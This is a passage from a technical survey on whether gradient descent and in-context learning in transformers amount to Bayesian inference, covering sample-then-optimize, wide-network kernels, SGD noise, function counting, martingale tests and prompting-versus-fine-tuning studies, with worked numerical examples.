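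The proof takes a few lines. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, so descent can change w₀ only within the space that the inputs span. Let P be the projection onto that space, and let X⁺y be the smallest weight vector that fits the data, which lies inside it. Descent then ends at

$$w_\infty = X^{+}y + (I-P)\,w_0.$$

The posterior has the same two parts. The data determine the part of w inside the span, which equals X⁺y, and give no information about the rest. Under an isotropic Gaussian prior the two parts are independent, so the rest keeps its prior distribution, which is the distribution of (I − P)w₀.

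In the earlier example of one noiseless observation with x = (1, 1) and y = 2, descent from (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5), and descent from (−1, 1) ends at (0, 2). Over random starts drawn from the prior, the final first weight has mean 1 and variance 0.5, the same as in the posterior. If the prior variances are 4 and 1 instead, descent gives the first weight a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.25, while its posterior mean is 1.6 and its posterior variance is 0.8. Preconditioning the gradient with the prior covariance restores the match.

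A posterior sample predicts a weight less accurately than the posterior mean does. If the posterior variance of the weight is V, the mean has an expected squared error of V and a single sample has 2V, because the sample and the true weight vary independently around the mean. Averaging k samples reduces the error to V(1 + 1/k), so the average of ten models trained from different random starts has an error 10% above that of the posterior mean. In this example, gradient descent from zero would reach the posterior mean in one run.

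### The change needed for noisy data

With noisy outputs, the posterior is also uncertain about the weights along the inputs, but descent on the squared error ends at the same values there on every run. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe a remedy from Osband and colleagues. For each sample, add fresh noise e to the outputs, with the same variance σ² as the real noise, and penalise distance from the random start:

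$$\|y + e - Xw\|^2 + \lambda\|w-w_0\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2.$$

In a direction with eigenvalue s, the minimum keeps a fraction λ/(s + λ) of the starting weight and s/(s + λ) of the least-squares estimate from the altered outputs. Its mean over many runs is the ridge solution, and its variance is

$$\tau^2\Big(\frac{\lambda}{s+\lambda}\Big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s}\Big(\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\Big)^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{s+\lambda},$$

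which is the posterior variance. When s = 4 and both variances are 1, the random start contributes 0.04 and the added noise 0.16. Leaving out the added noise would therefore make the samples far too similar in this direction.

*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a closed form for the same sample, but computing it takes time that grows with the cube of the number of observed outputs. An optimiser can avoid that calculation, and *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) develops a sampling method for models too large for exact inference. Each new sample still needs its own optimisation.

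*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) uses such samples to compare models. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives to the whole data set before fitting it. This equals the product of the probabilities the model gives to each example after learning from the earlier ones. The method trains on the first few examples, scores the resulting sample on the next one, and repeats this through the data set. The total score is on average a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. In a test where only the first 15 of 30 features were informative, the method selected the same best model with samples from gradient descent as with exact posterior samples. The bound from gradient descent was slightly looser because the step size was fixed.

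### Very wide networks

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves that very wide neural networks train almost as if they were linear in their weights. As the width grows, the weights move so little from their starting values that the output stays close to a linear function of those movements. With squared error, this gives an exact formula for the trained network.

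The formula uses two kernels, which are functions of a pair of inputs. K(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ over random starting weights. It defines the network's prior over functions, which is a Gaussian process at infinite width. The tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how far a gradient step on x′ moves the output at x. With one training example (x₁, y₁), the network starts as a random function f₀ and ends as

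$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{\Theta(x_1,x_1)}\,\big(y_1 - f_0(x_1)\big).$$

Bayes' rule gives the same formula with K in place of Θ. Training only the last layer makes the two formulas identical, because the last layer's contribution to Θ is K. The earlier layers then provide fixed random features for a linear model, so the proof for linear models applies. Training the other layers too adds their contributions to Θ, but the covariance of the functions at initialization is still K.

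We can calculate the effect for a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero. Suppose the inputs have length 1, the training output is 1, and the new input is at 60° to the training input. The initial weights are Gaussian, scaled so that each output has variance 1. K is 0.609 between the two inputs and 1 between an input and itself. The corresponding values of Θ are 0.942 and 2. The table shows the distribution of the prediction over random initial weights.

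| Training method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (exact posterior) | 0.609 | 0.629 |
| All layers | 0.471 | 0.648 |
| All layers, with He's correction | 0.471 | 1.556 |

Before training, the networks are samples from the prior with covariance K, so a Bayesian with that prior would predict 0.609. Training all the layers gives 0.471. Lee and colleagues conclude that fully trained wide networks are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model. They note a possible exception when one kernel is a multiple of the other, as in a linear network without bias terms.

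*Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (2022) shows that, in the limit of infinite width, shifting and rescaling the last layer's weights alone turns the posterior over all the weights into the prior. Exact Bayesian inference in such a network therefore learns in the last layer, whereas gradient descent spreads the learning over every layer.

He and colleagues correct the mismatch by adding an untrained random function with covariance Θ − K to each network. The starting functions then have covariance Θ, which matches the gradient updates, and each trained network is an exact posterior sample in the limit. The correction makes training Bayesian by changing the prior's covariance from K to Θ to suit gradient descent, much as early stopping is Bayesian under a prior derived from the stopping time.

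The corrected networks disagree more with one another. He and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-width limit, an ensemble of them is never more confident than an ordinary deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starts. To test whether the lower confidence helps, they trained ensembles to predict flight delays using 700,000 records from early 2008. The corrected ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones on flights soon after the training period but better on later flights, when conditions had changed more.

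The results on images were mixed. After training on handwritten digits, the corrected ensembles had an error rate about 0.2 percentage points higher on digits. But on a mix of digits and unfamiliar images, their error rate was over 15% lower among predictions made with at least 60% confidence. In a harder test with colour photographs, the correction gave no clear advantage on unfamiliar images. All the proofs assume that the weights stay close to their starting values, so they don't cover networks that learn substantially new features.

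*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation* (2026) extends this theory to a measure of uncertainty that takes less computation. In random network distillation, one network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed, and a large error indicates that an input is unfamiliar. The paper proves that, at infinite width, the squared error equals the variance of a deep ensemble's predictions. Lee and colleagues' result implies that this variance is generally not a posterior variance.

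### Noise from random batches

Sample-then-optimize gets its randomness from the starting weights and, for noisy data, from the altered outputs. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) study the randomness from the batches. With a constant step size, this noise keeps pushing the weights away from the minimum, and the slope of the loss pulls them back.

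Let N be the number of training examples, S the batch size and ε the step size. The loss is the average negative log posterior per example, A is its matrix of curvatures at the minimum, and C is the covariance of the gradient from one example. Mandt and colleagues show that the weights settle into a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ satisfies

$$\Sigma A + A\Sigma = \frac{\varepsilon}{S}\,C.$$

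Near the minimum, the posterior is also approximately Gaussian, with covariance (NA)⁻¹. Substituting that for Σ gives the condition for a match:

$$C = \frac{2S}{\varepsilon N}\,I.$$

The gradient noise must have the same variance in every direction, and the step size must suit that variance.

Real gradient noise usually has a different shape. If the model is correct and the data set is large, C approximately equals A, so the noise is larger in steep directions. The equation then gives Σ = (ε/2S)I, which is the same spread in every direction, whereas the posterior is narrower in steep directions. With 1,000 examples, batches of 10, and curvatures of 4 and 1, the posterior variances are 0.00025 in the steep direction and 0.001 in the shallow one. The single step size that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the SGD distribution to the posterior is 0.008, which gives a variance of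 0.0004 in both directions. If the noise variance were 2.5 in each direction instead, the same step size would reproduce the posterior exactly.

Preconditioning with the inverse of the noise covariance, suitably scaled, also gives an exact match to the posterior. Mandt and colleagues find that momentum changes the size of the spread but not its shape, so it doesn't help. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics instead adds artificial noise of the right shape to each step. As the step size shrinks, the added noise dominates the batch noise and the samples become exact, but the weights also explore the posterior more slowly.

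The analysis assumes Gaussian noise with a constant covariance, small steps, and a loss that curves upwards in every direction around one minimum. Networks with more weights than examples break these assumptions. Their loss is flat in many directions, and if they fit every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, so the batch noise vanishes. In the noiseless linear model, all the posterior's spread lies in those flat directions and comes from the random start. The results of Matthews and Mandt therefore apply to different parts of the weight space, and neither covers a typical network on its own.

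*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a similar condition. If the gradient noise were constant and equal in every direction, SGD would follow Langevin dynamics at a temperature that depends on the step size and batch size. A true posterior sampler would also spend time around each minimum in proportion to the total posterior probability there, so it would spend more time around a broad minimum than a narrow one of equal depth. To match those proportions, SGD would have to move between minima. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it.

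### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, so training might match the posterior over functions without matching the posterior over weights. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* tests this on binary classification problems. Mingard and colleagues define a function by the labels a network gives to the items in a test set, so a test set of 100 items has 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions.

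To estimate how often training finds each function, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks per setting from random starting weights. Training stopped after the first pass through the data that left no classification errors on the training set. They then counted how many networks gave each labelling of the test set.

The posterior probability of a function is the chance that a network with random weights computes it, given that the network labels the training set correctly. Suppose only three functions fit the training set, and random networks compute them with probabilities of 6, 3 and 1 in a billion. Their posterior probabilities are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Hardly any random networks fit a real training set, so the researchers couldn't estimate these probabilities by drawing networks and keeping the ones that fit. They used the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide network instead.

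For networks trained with squared error, they drew samples from the exact Gaussian process posterior and converted the outputs to labels by their sign. For networks trained with cross-entropy, they mostly used a likelihood that is 1 if every training label is correct and 0 otherwise. That posterior has no exact formula, so they used expectation propagation to approximate it with a Gaussian.

The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. The result held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, on images of digits and clothing, film reviews and radar measurements, and for Adam and three other variants of SGD. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training set varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The few most probable functions tended to be simple and accurate, and training found them most often. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias towards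 simple functions comes mainly from the relation between weights and functions, and is already present in random networks before training.

On the digits, changing the optimiser still produced small but measurable changes in how often each function appeared. The batch size also mattered with Adam, though changing the step size could compensate for it. A posterior depends on neither the optimiser nor the batch size, so training can't match the same posterior exactly at every setting. Mingard and colleagues describe the posterior as the first-order influence on which function training finds and the optimiser as a second-order one.

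### How much the counts can show

Counting functions across a million networks can't measure probabilities far below one in a million, so the close agreement covers only the most common functions, which span a small part of the probability range. For less common functions, the experiment shows only that training rarely finds them. With cross-entropy, the comparison also starts from the functions that training found, so it would not directly reveal a probable function that training missed.

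Comparing networks by their labels hides differences in their outputs. In the wide-network example, training all the layers lowers the average prediction from 0.609 to 0.471, yet 72% of the fully trained networks still give the new input a positive label, compared with 78% under the exact posterior. Detecting this difference from labels on one item would take many networks. Small differences of this kind could add up over a test set of 100 items, but a test set that small doesn't measure how the networks behave on all other inputs.

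The Gaussian process posterior is also only an approximation to the posterior of the networks that Mingard and colleagues trained. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves that the posterior over functions converges to the Gaussian process posterior as the width grows. This supports the approximation for wide networks but doesn't give the size of the error at a given width. Lee and colleagues' result implies that even infinitely wide networks, when trained to convergence on squared error, won't match this posterior exactly.

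### Sampling the posterior of real networks

A more direct test is to sample the posterior of a finite network without using a Gaussian process. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) did this for modern architectures in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The method proposes long moves through weight space, guided by gradients from the whole training set, and accepts or rejects each move so that the samples follow the posterior in the long run. It takes far too much computation for ordinary use.

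Averaging over these samples gave better predictions than standard training or deep ensembles on test data similar to the training data, but did surprisingly badly on test data from a different distribution. Deep ensembles' predictions were closer to this Bayesian average than those of a standard variational approximation, but still distinct from it.

If each trained network were an exact posterior sample, the averaged predictions of a large ensemble would converge to the Bayesian average. The difference in predictions is therefore evidence against exact sampling in these networks. It doesn't contradict the strong correlation that Mingard and colleagues found, because two distributions can favour the same labellings and still assign different probabilities to individual labels.

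Mingard and colleagues cite earlier Monte Carlo work by Wenzel and colleagues (2020), which also found a larger gap in generalisation between SGD and finite-width Bayesian networks than the Gaussian process comparisons did. Such results depend on how well the sampler explores the posterior. A chain that stays in one region can make the posterior look more different from SGD than it is. The results also depend on the choice of prior, since the distribution of starting weights in SGD may differ from the prior that the sampler uses.

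### Training time and Bayesian phase transitions

The comparisons so far concern where training ends, but a posterior also changes as data arrive. As the number of samples grows, it can switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more complex one, which researchers call a Bayesian phase transition. Carroll and colleagues use this kind of switch to explain why some transformers memorise their tasks late in training, with training steps in place of the number of samples.

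The substitution can predict the order of the two solutions without predicting when the network switches between them. A posterior shifts its probability from one region of weight space to another regardless of what lies between them, but SGD has to move the weights through the space in between. If a high barrier separates the regions, SGD may stay in the first long after the posterior has shifted to the second. A path that slopes steadily downhill could instead bring the network to the second region sooner than the posterior. A barrier could be another reason why Carroll and colleagues' networks with many training tasks stayed near ridge regression.

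Another recent line of work finds Bayesian quantities in the individual training steps. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, considers a model that computes a distance d from an input to each of several learned prototypes. If the likelihood of prototype j is proportional to exp(−dⱼ), the log-likelihood of the input is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the sum of these terms. Its derivative with respect to dⱼ is

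$$-\frac{e^{-d_j}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}},$$

which is minus the posterior probability that prototype j produced the input, if all prototypes were equally likely beforehand. For distances of 1 and 2, these probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so the nearer prototype receives about 2.7 times as much of the training signal. Expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting mixtures, weights its updates by the same probabilities.

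These probabilities concern which prototype produced one input. They don't form a posterior over the weights, and following the gradient still leads to a single set of weights. Oursland acknowledges that the identity is classical, and his new claim is that common training losses contain it without modification. He limits his account to training. He thinks the Bayesian predictions that Agarwal and colleagues measured inside prompts are the end result of such training, and that individual training steps don't make them.

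### From training to prompts

Evidence that SGD samples from a posterior gives little direct support to the claim about predictions inside a prompt. A frozen transformer that runs gradient descent from zero on a fixed prompt has no source of randomness, so it gives the same answer every time. This is an advantage under squared error, because a posterior sample would have twice the expected error of the posterior mean.

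The results could matter indirectly, because training the weights determines which procedure a transformer applies to its prompts. Suppose that, at a given size, a gradient step and some other procedure predict equally accurately. If many more weight settings compute the gradient step, a posterior over weights will give it more probability, and training will produce it more often if Mingard and colleagues are right. Gradient descent would then be common in small transformers because training finds it easily. There would be no need for Panwar and colleagues' explanation that no other procedure of the same size comes closer to the Bayesian predictor.

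The two explanations make different predictions when another procedure is the same size as gradient descent and more accurate, but occupies a much smaller part of weight space. Panwar's hypothesis then predicts the more accurate procedure, while a strong bias towards common functions could still produce gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues' counting method could help distinguish the explanations, with many small transformers in place of the classifiers and a set of fixed prompts in place of the test images. The architectures they list don't include transformers, and their tasks were ordinary classification, so their results don't show which procedures are common among a transformer's weight settings.

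## Tests on pretrained language models

Nobody can write down the prior of a language model pretrained on text. The text mixes an unknown number of tasks, and most documents don't consist of worked examples. Even for a simple task such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, no formula gives the probability of a particular review. Researchers therefore can't compute the posterior and compare it with a model's predictions, as they could for small transformers.

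Researchers derive a property that every predictor of a given kind must have, then check whether a language model has it. A model that lacks the property isn't that kind of predictor, but one that has it could still be a different kind that shares the property.

### Changing the order of the examples

A Bayesian predictor that treats the examples as exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, multiplies one likelihood per example, and the product is the same in any order. Full-batch gradient descent sums one gradient per example before each step, so order doesn't affect it either. One-pass gradient descent takes a step on each example in turn, so its result usually depends on the order.

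The table shows estimates of one unknown quantity from measurements of 2 and 4. The noise and prior variances are both 1, and every procedure starts from zero.

| Procedure | 2, then 4 | 4, then 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, constant quantity | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One full-batch gradient step of size 1/3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One pass, step sizes 1/2 then 1/3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One pass, step size 1/2 throughout | 2.50 | 2.00 |
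| Bayesian, quantity drifts with variance 1/2 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

Order dependence doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because each has versions with and without it. Topics drift over the course of a text, so giving recent examples more weight may be appropriate for a language model trained on text, and the model may keep doing so even when the examples in a prompt are independent.

Language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in their prompts. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, use this to argue that in-context learning isn't equivalent to gradient descent. If an algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning, reordering the examples must change both outputs by the same amount. Reordering doesn't change the output of full-batch gradient descent at all, so it can't be equivalent, whether it updates the whole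 language model or a smaller model implicit in its weights. The same reasoning rules out exact Bayesian inference with exchangeable examples, although Shen and colleagues apply it only to gradient descent.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues reply in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) that the discrepancy disappears if gradient descent processes the examples one at a time. Shen and colleagues had also tested order-sensitive variants of gradient descent. They gave the 2023 model LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. The model's output probabilities varied significantly more across orders when the examples were in the prompt than when it was trained on them with SGD or Adam.

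That comparison depends on the learning rate. In the table's example, one pass with a constant step size η gives estimates that differ by 2η² between the two orders. The difference is 0.5 for η = 1/2 and 0.02 for η = 0.1. Low sensitivity to order after fine-tuning could therefore come from small steps and isn't by itself evidence of a different algorithm.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

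Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on examples of a particular task. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, propose that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning of the language model itself. They start from linear attention. If q is the query and the example tokens have keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, the layer's output is

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q,$$

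where W₀q is the output with no examples in the prompt. A gradient step on a linear layer changes its weights by a sum of the same form, with the layer's inputs as keys and its scaled output errors as values. Dai and colleagues accordingly call the attention values "meta-gradients".

Linear attention has the same form as a gradient step whatever its values are, though it computes a gradient only if those values are the errors of some loss. Von Oswald and colleagues chose their weights to meet this condition, but the algebra gives no reason to expect a pretrained model to meet it.

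Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks. They compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on them for a single pass in the same order. Fine-tuning updated only the matrices that produce keys and values. For the smaller model, average accuracy was 55% with no examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in the prompt.

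Dai and colleagues examined the test items that each model got wrong without examples in the prompt but right after fine-tuning. With examples in the prompt, the smaller model got 86% of these items right and the larger model 89%. But any accurate method is likely to overlap heavily with fine-tuning. On one sentiment task, adding examples to the prompt raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 92.7%, so it must have corrected at least three-quarters of the original errors, whether or not it works like fine-tuning.

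Dai and colleagues measured how prompting and fine-tuning each changed the output of every attention layer, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two changes. It averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. Fine-tuning also made the attention weights somewhat more similar to those under prompting, with similarity rising from 0.34 to 0.44 in the smaller model.

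Dai and colleagues also added a momentum term to attention, by analogy with gradient descent, and trained models with 350 million parameters. Average accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. This is only indirect evidence, because the extra term is a running average that favours recent tokens, and this preference could help for other reasons. They note that it is known to help language modelling.

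### Problems with the similarity scores

Deutch and colleagues repeated the internal comparisons on the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that the scores were misleading. The first problem is that Dai and colleagues rescaled each layer's output to length 1 before calculating how it had changed. Suppose the original output z has length 1, and prompting and fine-tuning add two unrelated random vectors, r and r′, each of length √3 and perpendicular to z. Both new outputs have length 2, so after rescaling the changes are

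$$\frac{z+r}{2}-z = \frac{r-z}{2}, \qquad \frac{z+r'}{2}-z = \frac{r'-z}{2}.$$

Both contain −z/2, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.25 even though r and r′ have nothing in common. Without the rescaling, the average similarity on the real tasks fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The second problem is the baseline. A transformer with random weights can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows must come from something other than a learned algorithm. The table gives averages over the five tasks for which Deutch and colleagues report this comparison. The second measure is the attention-weight score, corrected to compare changes in the attention weights instead of the weights themselves.

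| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, with pretrained embeddings and normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Fully random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Pretraining either made no difference to the score on attention outputs or lowered it. This removes most of the original scores' support for implicit fine-tuning. Pretraining did raise the average score on attention weights, although the fully random model scored slightly higher on two of the five tasks.

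Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads a prompt, the change at each layer depends only on earlier layers, while in ordinary fine-tuning the gradient for a layer also depends on all later layers. They tried a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own next-word prediction and learns only from that prediction's error. Over the six tasks, this raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights. The scores are still low, and they caution that the improvement may come from side effects such as larger updates.

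### Comparing the outputs

Shen and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B on four classification tasks, using one to eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer for 200 passes through the examples, then compared the ten most probable next words with those after prompting. Predictions from two prompts with the same examples in different orders were more similar to each other than either set was to the predictions of a fine-tuned model.

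However, on the task where Shen and colleagues checked, models from different fine-tuning runs also agreed poorly with one another. Low overlap with prompting is therefore weak evidence that prompting isn't gradient descent, since two runs of gradient descent would fail the same test. The 200 passes also led to overfitting. On news classification, fine-tuning gave 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. In the exact results for regression, gradient descent was close to the Bayesian predictor only when it stopped early, so running it to convergence doesn't test the most plausible version, which is gradient descent with early stopping.

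They also object to the hand-built weights in the constructions of von Oswald and Akyürek. In von Oswald's construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, and LLaMA's matrices are much less sparse. But the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates, which keeps inputs and outputs in separate entries of each token. Rotating the coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes, so LLaMA's lack of sparsity doesn't rule out the construction.

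The fine-tuning studies also use "gradient descent" in a different sense from most of the theory. Deutch and colleagues point out that Dai takes the gradient with respect to the transformer's own weights, while von Oswald takes it with respect to a small linear model of the task. Panwar's hypothesis is about gradient descent in von Oswald's sense, so the failure of Dai's evidence doesn't count against it. Even if that evidence had held up, it wouldn't have confirmed the hypothesis, because none of these comparisons includes other computations of the same size.

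All three papers used models from 2023 or earlier. None of the later work discussed below repeats their comparisons on a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Predictions after imagined data

Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's bias has seen one head. The probability of heads on the next flip is 2/3. Now let the predictor imagine that flip, drawing it from its own prediction, and update as if it were real. With probability 2/3 it imagines heads and moves to 3/4, and with probability 1/3 it imagines tails and moves to 1/2. The average is

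$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

exactly where it started. Imagined data contain no information about the coin, so they can't change a Bayesian prediction on average. This is the martingale property, and every Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data has it.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The prompts contained coin flips, Gaussian numbers with variance 1, or short text records of whether a patient had a symptom and a disease. The models continued each sequence many times, and Falck and colleagues checked whether the average value stayed constant along the continuations and whether the correlation between items depended on how far apart they were. They compared the results with 95% intervals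 from a Bayesian reference model.

After 50 observed flips, most models stayed inside the intervals for continuations of 25 flips. GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent in continuations of 100 flips. On Gaussian data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the reference model in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on the patient records.

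A third check measured each model's uncertainty about the coin by having it continue the same prompt many times and comparing the frequency of heads across the continuations. For a Bayesian, the spread of these frequencies should halve when the number of observed flips quadruples, provided the continuations lengthen in proportion. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips.

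Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The choice of reference prior probably doesn't explain the failures. In one coin test, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favoured a low probability of heads changed the intervals by only about 0.0001. But both priors assume a coin that never changes. A Bayesian who expects a Gaussian quantity to drift at random would fail another check that Falck and colleagues used, on the average square, because the expected drift leaves the average forecast unchanged but makes later values less certain.

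Occasional lapses could also cause failures. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each item, the chance of at least one lapse is 22% over 25 items and 63% over 100. Violations on short continuations are therefore more convincing than those on long ones. Falck and colleagues used short continuations and removed outliers because of such lapses. The violations rule out exact Bayesian prediction under an exchangeable prior, but the capacity hypothesis is only that limited models approximate it.

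Passing the martingale test wouldn't have ruled out gradient descent either. Online gradient descent with a constant step size can estimate the probability of heads as p and, after each flip, move p a fixed fraction η of the way towards 1 for heads or 0 for tails. When this predictor draws the flip from its own prediction, p changes by η(p − p) = 0 on average, so the predictor satisfies the martingale property for every η. It would fail the check on uncertainty, though, because its continuations don't become more consistent as the observed sequence grows.

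The tested models date from 2020 to 2023. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) still cites the experiments of Falck and colleagues as the martingale test on language models and mentions no repeat on newer models.

### Averaging over orderings

*LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (Chlon et al., 2025) responds to the martingale result. Chlon and colleagues argue that positional encodings make some violation of the martingale property unavoidable for any one ordering of the input, but that the model is close to optimal when averaged over orderings. Their experiments used GPT-3, so they add no evidence about current models.

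Averaging over orderings removes order dependence from any predictor, Bayesian or not. In the table of measurements, one-pass gradient descent with step size 1/2 gives 2.50 or 2.00, depending on the order. The average, 2.25, doesn't depend on the order, but it isn't the Bayesian answer for a constant quantity, which is 2.00. The reply therefore depends on showing that the averaged predictions have the right values. Even then, a user who writes one prompt gets the prediction for only one ordering, including that prediction's error.

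### How predictions improve with more examples

Another consequence of Bayesian inference is the shape of the learning curve. Suppose a model considers a finite list of tasks, where task m has prior probability ρₘ and gives each correct answer probability pₘ. After n examples, the Bayesian probability of the next correct answer is

$$\frac{\sum_m \rho_m\, p_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m\, p_m^{\,n}}.$$

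If the right task has prior probability 0.1 and produces correct answers with probability 0.8, while the only alternative produces them with probability 0.4, the predicted probability of a correct answer rises from 0.44 with no examples to 0.66 with four and 0.79 with eight. It rises slowly at first because the low prior on the right task outweighs the evidence from the first few examples.

In *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning* (2024), Arora and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to small GPT-2-style models trained on synthetic data and to pretrained language models. They found that the curves fit about as well as earlier formulas with no Bayesian interpretation. Their version replaces n with Kn, where K is an efficiency constant that lets each example count for more or less than it would under Bayes' rule. With K = 1/2, the model in the example would need eight examples to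 reach 0.66.

This constant makes the curve compatible with gradient descent. Bayes' rule over a finite list of tasks is a mirror descent step of size 1, so a step of size K gives exactly the posterior with Kn in place of n. A good fit with K different from 1 could mean either that the model does Bayesian inference but discounts the evidence, or that it takes a gradient step of a size other than 1. The fit helps predict how many examples a model will need, but it can't show which procedure the model uses. The study predates the models of 2025 and 2026, and no other paper in this section repeats it on them.

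### Recovering beliefs from continuations

Most of these tests compare single predictions or averages, which can match even when the underlying beliefs differ greatly. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two regression weights and one observation, x = (1, 1) and y = 1. A Gaussian prior and a prior that puts extra probability on weights of zero both give a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5). For the new input (1, −1), both predict zero on average, but the predictive distribution has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the other.

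Their method recovers the model's whole implied posterior from its own continuations. The model extends a prompt many times, and the researchers estimate the task from each completed sequence, for instance by taking the frequency of ones or fitting a regression. If the sequences are exchangeable and long enough, these estimates are samples from the implied posterior. Starting from an empty prompt gives the implied prior. For a small transformer trained on coin flips with a uniform prior, a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros gave estimates close to the exact posterior, which has mean 0.18.

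The method can also distinguish between procedures that pass the martingale test. The constant-step predictor always ends up producing only heads or only tails if its continuations run long enough. Its predictions therefore imply that every coin has two heads or two tails, even when it predicts heads with probability 1/2. With a Bayesian that has a uniform prior, the frequency of heads would vary across continuations.

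Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to transformers trained on regression, coloured balls drawn from urns, and Markov chains. In each case, the recovered posterior moved from the discrete prior towards the general one as the number of training tasks grew, as earlier studies had inferred from predictions. But when a regression network trained on eight tasks received examples of a new task, its recovered posterior matched neither candidate. The network's actual posterior may differ from both, or its continuations may not be close enough to exchangeable for the method to work. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

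They used small networks trained for the purpose and say that nobody knows whether the method transfers to large language models. The violations Falck and colleagues found are a reason for caution. If a model's average prediction drifts as it continues a sequence, the recovered distribution partly reflects that drift, so researchers can't read it as the model's belief about the original examples.

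### Signs of uncertainty inside larger models

At the end of 2025, Agarwal and colleagues followed their work on exact posteriors in small transformers with *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, a study of production language models. They examined models from the Pythia, Phi-2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, which date from 2023 and 2024. In the last layer, the attention values lay mainly along one direction, and their positions along it correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's prediction. They had seen similar structure in the small transformers that matched exact posteriors.

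A correlation with entropy in the last layer is weak evidence for Bayesian inference, because the final layers of any language model must contain the information that determines its output probabilities. The more informative experiment removed the direction from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Removing it disrupted the internal pattern, while removing random directions did not. However, removing it didn't cause a correspondingly specific loss of Bayesian-like behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the model's uncertainty but isn't the only place where the model computes it. A model that reached its probabilities by gradient steps could represent its uncertainty in the same way.
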